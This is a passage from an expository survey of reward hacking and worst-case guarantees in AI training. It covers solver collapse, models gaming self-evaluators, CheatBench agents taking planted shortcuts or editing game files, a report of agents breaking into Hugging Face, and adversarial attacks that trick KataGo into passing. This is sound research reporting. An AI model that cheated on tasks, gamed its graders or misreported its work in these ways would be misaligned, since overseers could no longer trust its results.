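| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
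| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Someone who knew only the rewards would have wrongly predicted which model would score higher on the Python task. The model with real outputs in both rewards but no gate ended at 0.2 percent, while the model with the gate but no real outputs in either reward reached 67 percent.

The collapses without the gate happened in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the gap between its reward and its true accuracy rose to almost 1 within about 200 training steps. Agreement was nearly perfect but the answers were wrong, as in the last row of the earlier example. When the solver's reward used real outputs, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects. The reward for those programs was close to meaningless, so the solver could learn nothing useful from it. The small language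 has no such programs, and solvers rewarded using real outputs in that language stayed close to their starting accuracy even without the gate.

Pu and colleagues found that, without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on the Python task when its proposer had access to real outputs. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to such a proposer writing cleaner programs, which lead a solver's attempts to converge on an answer more quickly, whether or not that answer is right. This explanation is incomplete, because with the gate on, the same two rewards and only clean programs produced a solver that learned well. The paradox also concerns only the speed of the collapse. In the small language, the solver whose proposer used its own claims ended up worse, at 18 percent against 38.

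Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky gate, which let through a fraction of the programs it should have rejected. This experiment used the proposer's own claims and the solver's agreement as rewards. With a 5 percent leak, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test questions barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy on the Python task was 65.1 percent with a 20 percent leak but only 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. A broader average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value at the 40 percent leak, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the failure on the task the model was training for.

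A leak introduced partway through training lowered accuracy more than one present from the start. Pu and colleagues trained one model with a strict gate for 150 steps, then introduced a 5 percent leak. At step 500, its accuracy was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for a model that kept the strict gate. It is unclear why the same leak did so little harm when present from the start, and more runs would help rule out chance.

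### When reward keeps rising and accuracy falls

Developers can also let a second model, or a copy of the first, judge the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math problems this way. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?", and the reward grew with the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself.

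At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did for a model trained with the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator with solutions that asserted, without giving reasons, that logic allowed no other answer, or that repeated the final answer over and over.

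The objective was the same before and after the collapse. A developer who stopped at 90 percent would have seen good results and could easily have concluded that the objective was sound. So a promise based on this kind of reward should state how much training it covers, because more training gives the model more chances to find an unintended solution.

Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. In one, they averaged the judgments of four models, hoping the models would have different weaknesses. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model being trained found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. In the other, they showed the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly with 1 percent.

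### When a small error in the reward is safe

Many developers train a reward function on data, such as people's ratings of answers, and then train the agent to maximize it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves when an accurate learned reward function ensures that the agent will be good. The paper measures harm as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best possible agent would.

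The theorem shows that if the reward function's expected error on test data is low enough, then even the worst-case regret is low. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward function with that error can still lead to an agent with high regret. No single level of accuracy is therefore safe for every data distribution.

A learned reward function can have a low average error and still lead an agent to make a bad choice. Suppose an agent chooses a single answer, and true rewards run from 0 to 1. The learned function is exactly right except on one kind of answer, which makes up one in a thousand answers in the data. That kind of answer has a true reward of 0, but the function gives it 1. The best answer has a true reward of 0.9, and the function scores it correctly. The average error is 0.001, but an agent that maximizes the learned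 reward will always give the worthless answer and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

Ruling this out requires an average error that is small compared with how often the rarest answer appears. If every answer makes up at least a share d of the data, and the average error is ε, then the error on any single answer is at most ε/d. The answer with the highest learned reward is then at most 2ε/d worse than the best answer. If d is one in a thousand, keeping that gap below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. A language model can write an astronomical number of different answers, most of which never appear in the data, so a bound of this kind gives no guarantee.

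The trouble arises because the reward function's accuracy is measured on the answers people collected, while training moves the agent toward the highest-scoring answers, which may be very rare in that data. A common precaution is to penalize the agent for straying too far from its original behavior, but Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain even with this penalty.

This may also explain why such a small number of true answers helped in the math experiment. Rentschler and Roberts used the answers throughout training, so they applied to whatever the model was writing, including its newest tricks. A fixed set of ratings covers only the kinds of answers that existed when the ratings were collected.

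### Comparing the reward with a hidden score

Researchers can measure the difference between the written objective and the intended one by building an environment with two scores. The agent sees one as its reward, and the other, which it never sees, measures how well it does what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used a set of small grid games like this, originally built for older kinds of agents.

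In a game called Boat Race, the agent is supposed to go around a track and gets a reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, stepped onto an arrow tile, stepped back, and repeated this until the episode ended. It noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Its instructions did not mention laps, so it may not have known the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested this possibility on another model by telling it to complete laps. That model's hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, but the best possible score is around 45, so not knowing the goal was only part of the problem.

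Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward in several of these games. The visible reward went up, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. According to them, the models were already competent enough to find a behavior that earned reward, and settled on it before trying the safer alternative.

A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile that interrupts the agent for an object to collect and walked into it. The score is therefore not good evidence that the model accepts shutdown.

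### How often current agents cheat

The strongest current agents carry out long tasks on computers, where there are many ways to get a good result without doing the work. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often they do this in ten categories of task. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but also contains a clue to a shortcut. For example, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image file refers to another file that contains the coordinates. An agent that notices this clue counts as cheating only if it then reads the coordinates. One category instead measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates toward the user's opinion.

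| Agent | Average over ten categories | Board games only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% |

These figures show what agents do when honest work keeps failing and a shortcut is available, not how often they cheat in everyday work. In several tasks, honest work cannot pass the check. The checker in the writing task accepts only text that is nearly identical to another candidate's, and the one in the jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

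An agent's stated intentions are a poor guide to what it will do. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and a log contained the location of a colleague's passing designs. After seven of its own designs failed, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. Agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty cheated in 75 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the rest.

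Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate from 47 to 3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46 to 13 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated 59 percent of the time. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 42 to 97 percent on the nine categories that involve files and tools when it used them through a general-purpose program instead of its maker's own. Neither change altered the model's weights or training objective, so a guarantee about an agent's behavior has to specify its instructions and software too.

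On four of the tasks, Phan and colleagues also compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones from the same companies. The older models cheated less often. They found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to use the ones they found. GPT-5 still cheated on 95 percent of the photographs.

Such cases are hard to count. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for an agent that solves a test with information it was not supposed to have. It warns that its counts depend on a transcript-reading tool that can miss cases. Cheating has also spread beyond tests. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how their evaluation was scored. Whether such agents want reward for its own sake is a separate question.

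### How much a win-or-lose game protects

One could reasonably object that none of this applies to a game like Go, because the rules define victory completely, a computer can determine the winner without error, and winning is exactly what the designers want. On this view, the agent has no evaluator to fool or flawed measure to exploit.

For a program like KataGo, this reply is largely right. KataGo can only choose legal moves, so it can't edit the score or interfere with the referee. The experiments with the small artificial language also support the reply. When every task had one definite answer and the reward used it, the solver didn't collapse, even without a filter on the data. Rewarding a clear result makes a program much less likely to earn the reward in an unintended way, but it doesn't make the program play well in every position, as KataGo's losses to an opponent built to beat it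 show.

Go's protection against unintended behavior comes from rules that match the designers' idea of the game, not just from having a winner and a loser. Hide-and-seek also has two sides with opposing goals, but its agents still removed ramps and ran out of the arena. The designers of a Go agent know every legal move, while in hide-and-seek the simulator's physics determined what was possible, and the designers had only a rough idea of what it allowed.

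It also disappears when the agent can act outside the game. In CheatBench's board games, agents start from a favorable position in chess or Go and have to win. Besides making moves, they can read and write files and send requests to other programs. The rules of chess are unchanged, but these abilities give the agent more ways to get a win recorded. One file shows how to reach a chess or Go engine that will suggest moves. Grok 4.7 cheated in all of these games, and GPT-6 Sol in 82 percent of them, by asking for outside help or changing the game's files.

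How often agents use such an opportunity depends on details outside the rules of the game. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which the instructions said that the test would measure agents' ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Agents had access to a chess engine, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were allowed to use it. GPT-6 Astra consulted it in 90 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. With one sentence changed to say that the test would measure their chess ability with other players, the rates fell to 15 percent for Astra and zero for Fable.

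## Checking whether self-play reaches unbeatable play

A Go program will play well in every position only if training reaches the best possible play or comes close. Self-play seems well suited to this because the opponent improves as fast as the agent and can punish any weakness the agent is able to find. Mathematicians have proved that some idealized forms of self-play end in unbeatable play, but KataGo and similar programs train differently, so the proofs don't guarantee the same result for them.

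### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be the first player's average payoff when they use policy π and the opponent uses σ. Suppose the first player has to reveal π in advance, and the opponent then picks the σ that makes this payoff lowest, called a best response. The value of the game, v, is the highest average payoff the first player can still secure. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that v is the same if the opponent has to reveal their policy first, provided that both players may choose moves at random.

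A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium policy averages at least v against every opponent. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2018) defines it as the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against a best response:

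e = v − min u(π, σ)

where the minimum runs over all possible opponents. No particular opponent can do more damage than the worst one, so for every σ,

u(π, σ) ≥ v − e

In a game with a value of zero, a policy with exploitability e therefore loses at most e per game on average. The derivation makes no assumption about how the opponent thinks or trains, so the bound also holds against opponents that nobody has built yet.

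Many games favor one side, as chess favors White. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) therefore averages exploitability over both sides, which cancels the advantage. If a win in Go counts as plus one and a loss as minus one, an exploitability of 0.3 means the best possible opponent, playing Black and White equally often, wins 65 percent of the games. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero, so the best possible opponent wins half of the games against it.

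The guarantee is about average results, so an equilibrium poker player can still lose many hands to bad luck. It also holds only in two-player zero-sum games. With three players, two can hurt the third by changing their policies together, even if all three started from an equilibrium.

### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of the game is zero. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, so this policy has an exploitability of 1.

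Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of games and loses 30 percent, for an average score of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.1. No mix of these replies scores higher than the best one, so the exploitability is 0.1.

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time has zero exploitability. But this policy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every game by playing paper. An unbeatable policy can therefore fall short of the best choice against weak opponents. A program can also top a tournament by beating weak opponents heavily while remaining easy to exploit.

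Suppose an agent trains at rock-paper-scissors by learning the best reply to its latest copy. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the next plays scissors, and then it returns to rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so a developer who compared only successive versions would think the agent was steadily improving. Yet every version has an exploitability of 1, and the agent will never improve.

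Fictitious play, a method from 1951, fixes this by making each new move the best reply to the whole record of earlier moves. The table shows a run that starts with rock and keeps the current move when two replies are equally good.

| Moves so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.08 |
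| 1,000 | 32.5% | 35.1% | 32.4% | 0.026 |

The average approaches the equal mix, but the latest move is still a single option that a good guesser can beat every time, so the guarantee holds only for an agent that plays the average.

Wang and colleagues cite results of this kind as a reason to hope that self-play produces robust agents. AlphaZero-style training differs from the procedures those results cover because its replies are only approximately the best, and because developers deploy a recent network rather than an average over the whole run.

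The second departure may matter less in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. Both Go players see the whole board, so perfect play never requires randomness, and the rules don't force training to cycle. If the value head were exactly right about every position, a program that always chose the move with the highest value would play perfectly, and further training would not change it. But a real value head is wrong about some positions, and self-play corrects only the errors that the program's own games expose.

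### A guarantee that researchers computed

The guarantee has held in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes that people play for money. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" the game, meaning that their policy was so close to equilibrium from the start of the game that the difference hardly matters.

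Their method belongs to the counterfactual regret minimization family, which lecture slides from Swarthmore College describe as self-play that reduces regret at each iteration. An option's regret is how much more it would have scored than the player's actual choice. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more, so next time the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Over many rounds, the player adds up each option's regrets and chooses among the options with positive totals in proportion to those totals. In poker, the program does this separately at every decision, weighting each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead to that decision.

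A program that drives both players' average regret toward zero also drives the exploitability of their average policies toward zero. Let U be the first player's average payoff over all rounds of training, and suppose neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed policy would have earned the first player more than U + ε on average against the opponent's past policies. Playing against each of those policies in turn earns the same on average as playing against their average, so nobody can earn more than U + ε against the opponent's average policy. By the same argument, nobody can earn more than −U + ε against the first player's average policy. Adding the two limits cancels U, and dividing by two gives an exploitability of at most ε.

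Bowling's group ran the computation on 4,800 processors for 68 days, using compression to reduce the storage needed from 262 tebibytes to 10.9. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A perfect opponent would therefore win about one big blind per thousand games on average. The researchers calculated this figure from the finished policy and the rules, so it doesn't depend on which opponents Cepheus played.

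Match results alone would not have revealed how much less exploitable Cepheus is than its predecessors. Polaris, an earlier program from the same university, beat professionals at this game in 2008. According to the Swarthmore slides, researchers now know that Polaris is exploitable for roughly a quarter of a big bet per game, hundreds of times as much as Cepheus.

Before Cepheus, developers usually made poker manageable by grouping hands of similar strength and solving the simplified game. The equilibrium guarantee then holds only in the simplified game, and an opponent in the real game can exploit the distinctions that the grouping removes. The resulting losses can be large. One attack cited by Timbers and colleagues won 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program that also relied on regret minimization. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds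 per hand, because they alternate between giving up half a big blind and a whole one. An algorithm with a proven guarantee can therefore still produce a very exploitable program.

### Why the same calculation is impossible in Go

Computing exploitability exactly can require going through the whole game tree. Limit hold'em has roughly 10^14 decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues, and Go has about 10^170. A computer that could check all of limit hold'em in one second would need about 10^156 seconds for Go, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Cepheus also stores numbers for the decisions in limit hold'em, which nobody could do for Go.

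In a game that ends in a win or a loss, a single mistake can also make a program fully exploitable. Suppose a Go program has a winning position at the start and always plays the same move in the same position. If it makes a losing mistake along even one line of play, an opponent who knows that line can repeat it and win every time. The program's exploitability from that side is then at its maximum, even if finding the line would take a million years. Randomness in the program's play can reduce its exploitability, but low exploitability in Go still requires almost perfect play against the opponent's best line.

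Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues show this with two policies for Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other, which they made by stopping a regret-minimizing algorithm after seven iterations, has an exploitability of 1.01. Their worst cases are nearly the same, but an attacking program took much longer to learn to beat the second policy. For a Go program, developers can often hope to estimate only how hard it is to attack.

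### Whether skill makes Go more transitive

Since nobody can compute the guarantee, some researchers have looked for a general reason to expect strong Go programs to be hard to exploit. Much depends on whether the game is transitive, as Elo ratings assume. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play generates a series of ever stronger agents if the game is approximately transitive. If it isn't, the aim is still a stronger agent, "but against whom is unclear".

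In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an optimistic account of Go. They argue that people enjoy games that reward practice and allow several styles of play. Among players of middling skill, styles can counter one another, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. As players improve, style matters less and the better player usually wins. A plot with skill on the vertical axis and the number of such cycles on the horizontal axis looks like a spinning top, with a wide middle and a narrow peak.

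"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies at middling skill levels that form a cycle, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof treats early moves as messages. If each player can send n bits of information before the game's result is beyond their control, the players can use those bits to announce which of 2^n strategies they are following. The two strategies can then steer the game to whatever result a table prescribes for that pair, and the table can prescribe results that form a cycle. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on half the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies.

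No sensible player would use these strategies, since they often lose on purpose. The proof therefore doesn't show how much cycling there is among strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues present the narrow peak as a hypothesis and support it with data from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But it also found AlphaZero-style xiangqi programs, saved at different points in one training run, that beat one another in a cycle. Self-play can evidently cycle in a serious board game, at least for part of training.

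Czarnecki and colleagues also describe an idealized version of their hypothesis, in which strategies fall into layers and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. They prove that a form of fictitious play with limited memory converges in such a game if its memory holds at least as many strategies as there are in the lowest layer it occupies. A cycle can't cross layers, because a lower strategy would then have to beat a higher one. The giant cycle in Go therefore lies within a single layer, and a program that started in that layer would need a memory of at least 2^1000 strategies to meet the condition. It might still converge with a smaller memory, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

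KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. These results form a cycle, so in the idealized version of this scheme, KataGo belongs to the same layer as the amateurs.

The spinning top may still be a good description of players who all try to play well against everyone. A collection of such players will show few cycles near the top if none of them prepared for one particular opponent, but a guarantee against any opponent must also hold against one who prepared specifically for the agent. Czarnecki and colleagues saw part of this problem. They mention human players who found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and argue that cycles can affect algorithms much more than they affect people.

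### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

Even if nobody can compute the best response to a Go program, it may be possible to train a good one. Timbers and colleagues freeze the program under test, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary learning problem for its opponent. The opponent trains much as AlphaZero does, except that its search uses the frozen program's policy head to predict that program's replies. The opponent's score is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

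They first tested the method on several small games, where they could compute an exact best response. Against near-equilibrium policies, the trained opponent earned between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of what the exact best response would earn.

Two AlphaZero agents for Go differed in how their value heads were trained. The stronger agent won about 77 percent of their games against each other. But a trained attacker won roughly 40 percent of its games against the stronger agent and 20 percent against the weaker one. A developer who picked the winner of the match would have deployed the agent that was easier to attack.

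Both figures are better read as a measure of how hard each agent was for this particular attacker to beat. Neither shows that the agents were exploitable in the formal sense. The best possible opponent wins half of its games even against a perfect player, so a win rate of 40 percent shows only that exploitability is at least −0.2, and exploitability can't be negative anyway.

The attacker did much better when Timbers and colleagues trained it first against AlphaZero with a single search simulation per move and then raised the number in stages to 800. They report win rates of around 90 percent with this curriculum. From the plotted results, Wang and colleagues read a win rate of 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional. A 65 percent win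 rate means its exploitability was at least 0.3, assuming the games were split evenly between Black and White.

More search made the agent harder to beat, but the attacker still came out ahead. An easier series of training opponents raised the attacker's win rate from 20 or 40 percent to 65 percent, so a failed attack does little to show that an agent is unbeatable. Results against Slumbot also depended on the attack. One attack won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but 3,763 once the attack's designers restricted it to checking and calling in the first two rounds of betting. Timbers and colleagues' own method won 1,259 from a close reproduction of Slumbot.

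### Nim, a small game that self-play fails to master

*Impartial Games*, which Bei Zhou and Søren Riis revised in January 2026, uses Nim to test whether Go's size explains all of this and whether self-play finds perfect play in a small enough game. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning rule in Nim uses the heap sizes written in binary, with their digits lined up in columns. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player wins by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns contain odd numbers of ones, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes them even.

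The rule depends on parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Someone who sees most of a Go board can usually make a decent guess about who is ahead, but covering one heap in Nim can leave no clue, because a single 1 in any column can change the answer. A network that improves by picking up partial patterns therefore has little to start from. Self-play makes learning harder still, because the wrong side often wins early games between bad players, and those results become wrong labels. Zhou and Riis had found in earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing about parity.

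They trained AlphaZero-style agents on three boards and compared the value network's verdicts with the exact rule.

| Heaps at the start | Possible positions | Value network names the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the value network did no better than chance, and the policy network was barely better than random. The agent still gained Elo points against its own earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training. Its rating correctly showed that it was beating those versions, but did not measure how far it was from perfect play.

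Even after more than four million simulations, the agent failed to find any of the three winning moves in the seven-heap starting position. That is over six times the number of positions in the game, so a program that listed every position and worked backward from the end would have solved it with far less computation.

Even on the smallest board, the agent had serious weaknesses. It gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9 percent. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, it gave 97.4 percent to taking eight. The value network correctly evaluated taking eight as a losing move. The search still tried the winning move only once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million, because the policy head had given it such a low probability.

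Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. Their clearest example has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A champion only needs to know to take both counters from the larger heap, since every later move just removes one heap. An expert also has to handle positions such as the heap of two beside 57 single counters, where the right move is to take just one counter from the larger heap. Finding that move requires working out whether the number of single counters is odd or even. An equilibrium guarantee requires only a champion, but the agent with seven heaps fell short of that too.

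Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to look for the cause. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network and reached about 80 percent accuracy. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, so the best policy was to take one counter at a time. The networks learned this within ten rounds of training.

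Both results are consistent with parity being the main obstacle. The second is weaker evidence, because "always take one" is about the easiest rule a game could have, and the change removed many other difficulties along with parity. The tables also fell well short of perfect play on a board with only 3,840 positions, so some of the trouble came from the training process. Zhou and Riis used one type of network and modest computing power, and they do not claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Their results do show that a correct objective, a tiny game and a rising rating are not enough to infer perfect play.

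The study drew wider attention when the journal *Machine Learning* published it in March 2026. Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), presents Nim as a useful diagnostic test because researchers know the correct move in every position. In it, Riis says that "impressive performance alone is not proof" that a system has learned the underlying principle.

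By then, Riis had found a partial remedy. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration page, compares networks given only the current position with networks also given the previous one. The first kind stays near chance, while the second can learn to undo the imbalance created by the opponent's last move, which is much easier because only one heap has changed. The rule depends on the columns being even before the opponent moved, so it should help an agent that has played correctly so far more than one that takes over an arbitrary position.

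### Training that aims at equilibrium

Other methods change what the agent trains against. The best-known family is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. PSRO keeps every agent it has trained and records in a table how each performs against the others. It finds the equilibrium mix of agents for that table, trains a new agent to beat the mix, and adds it to the table.

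In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO reaches unbeatable play with three agents, while training against the latest copy never does. PSRO starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no new agent can beat that mix on average. If the training step always finds a best response, its failure to beat the mix proves that the mix is unbeatable.

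That condition can fail in a large game, because the training step is ordinary reinforcement learning, which can miss an exploit. PSRO would then stop too early and appear to have succeeded. The first attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero in Go would have led to this mistake. It lost most of its games, although a better-trained attacker could beat the same agent.

Much of the later work tries to make the agents more varied. Balduzzi and colleagues' version encourages agents to specialize in beating different opponents, and it outperformed existing methods in two resource-allocation games with a lot of cycling. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) warns that an algorithm without enough variety can get stuck in a cycle that is easy to exploit. It compares several PSRO methods with plain self-play, partly on tables of results from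 28 real games. *A-PSRO* (2023) similarly finds that methods which improve a single strategy step by step often stagnate when strategies beat one another in cycles. But low exploitability in such a table covers only the strategies in it, and a table made before anyone trained KataGo's adversary would not have included that adversary.

Developers of programs for complex video games have taken a more practical route. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. This adds the kind of opponents that matter most for worst-case play, but it protects only against the weaknesses the exploiters find. Another approach trains a policy to lower its estimated exploitability while a group of candidate opponents trains to raise the estimate. It has outperformed earlier methods in games with continuous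 choices, but weak opponents would make a policy look safer than it is.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) addresses cycling directly. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. Training penalizes DeepNash for straying from a reference policy, which damps the cycling until play settles. The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, this brings the latest policy itself to equilibrium, so DeepNash doesn't need to play an average of all its earlier policies. DeepNash reached the top three on a Stratego website, but that ranking only reflects its results against people. Stratego is an even larger game than Go, so nobody can compute how much a perfect opponent would win against DeepNash.

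## Searching for the worst case in superhuman Go programs

Nobody can compute how badly KataGo could lose, but anyone with enough computing power can try to train an opponent that beats it. Wang and colleagues published their first attempt in November 2022 and presented the full results at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero at about the same time, but AlphaZero may not have been superhuman at the settings they used. KataGo was clearly superhuman, and Wang's team chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. As far as they knew, their attack was the first to consistently beat top Go programs that search deeply, without replaying a game the program had already lost.

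The project grew out of a board position that one of the researchers built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any two. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 percent of the time, so KataGo doesn't play well in every legal position. But no real game would produce this position, so we can't infer from it whether an opponent could beat KataGo starting from an empty board.

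### What the attacker could see and do

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. Its advantage came from preparation. The researchers gave it gray-box access, which means it could feed KataGo's network any position and read the output, but could not see the weights. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access. The researchers also kept KataGo's weights fixed, as most developers do when they deploy trained networks, so KataGo never learned from its losses.

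A high win rate against KataGo wouldn't by itself prove that KataGo had a particular weakness, because a stronger Go program would beat it too. The researchers therefore tracked how much computing power the attack needed. They also tested whether the wins were transitive by looking for a player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary using AlphaZero's method with a few changes. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. The adversary instead played against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. They call this victim-play.

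The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies using KataGo's policy head, not its own, as in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero. It can therefore find moves that a good player would punish but that KataGo answers badly.

These predictions are exact only when KataGo plays without search, because a victim that searches may find a better reply than its policy head suggests. A more accurate version of the attack runs KataGo's whole search each time it needs a reply, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. For an adversary with 600 visits and a victim with 4,096, it could require evaluating about 2.5 million extra positions per move. The researchers trained their adversaries with the version that uses only the policy head.

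The adversary's network was small, taking about a fiftieth as much compute to run as KataGo's, and it started with random weights. A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, so the results alone would have taught the adversary little. To get around this, the researchers kept KataGo's practice of also training the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which let the adversary learn from games it lost. They also gave it a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so the adversary could start with a weak one and move on once it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it then faced the latest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and had to win 75 percent of games to advance.

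### Tricking KataGo into passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them. A computer needs a fixed rule, and many programs use Tromp-Taylor. Under this rule, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a single enemy stone left on the board can make a large area worthless.

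The first adversary took advantage of this. It claimed one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and placed some weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured them and won by a huge margin, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and its corner counted while most of KataGo's area scored nothing.

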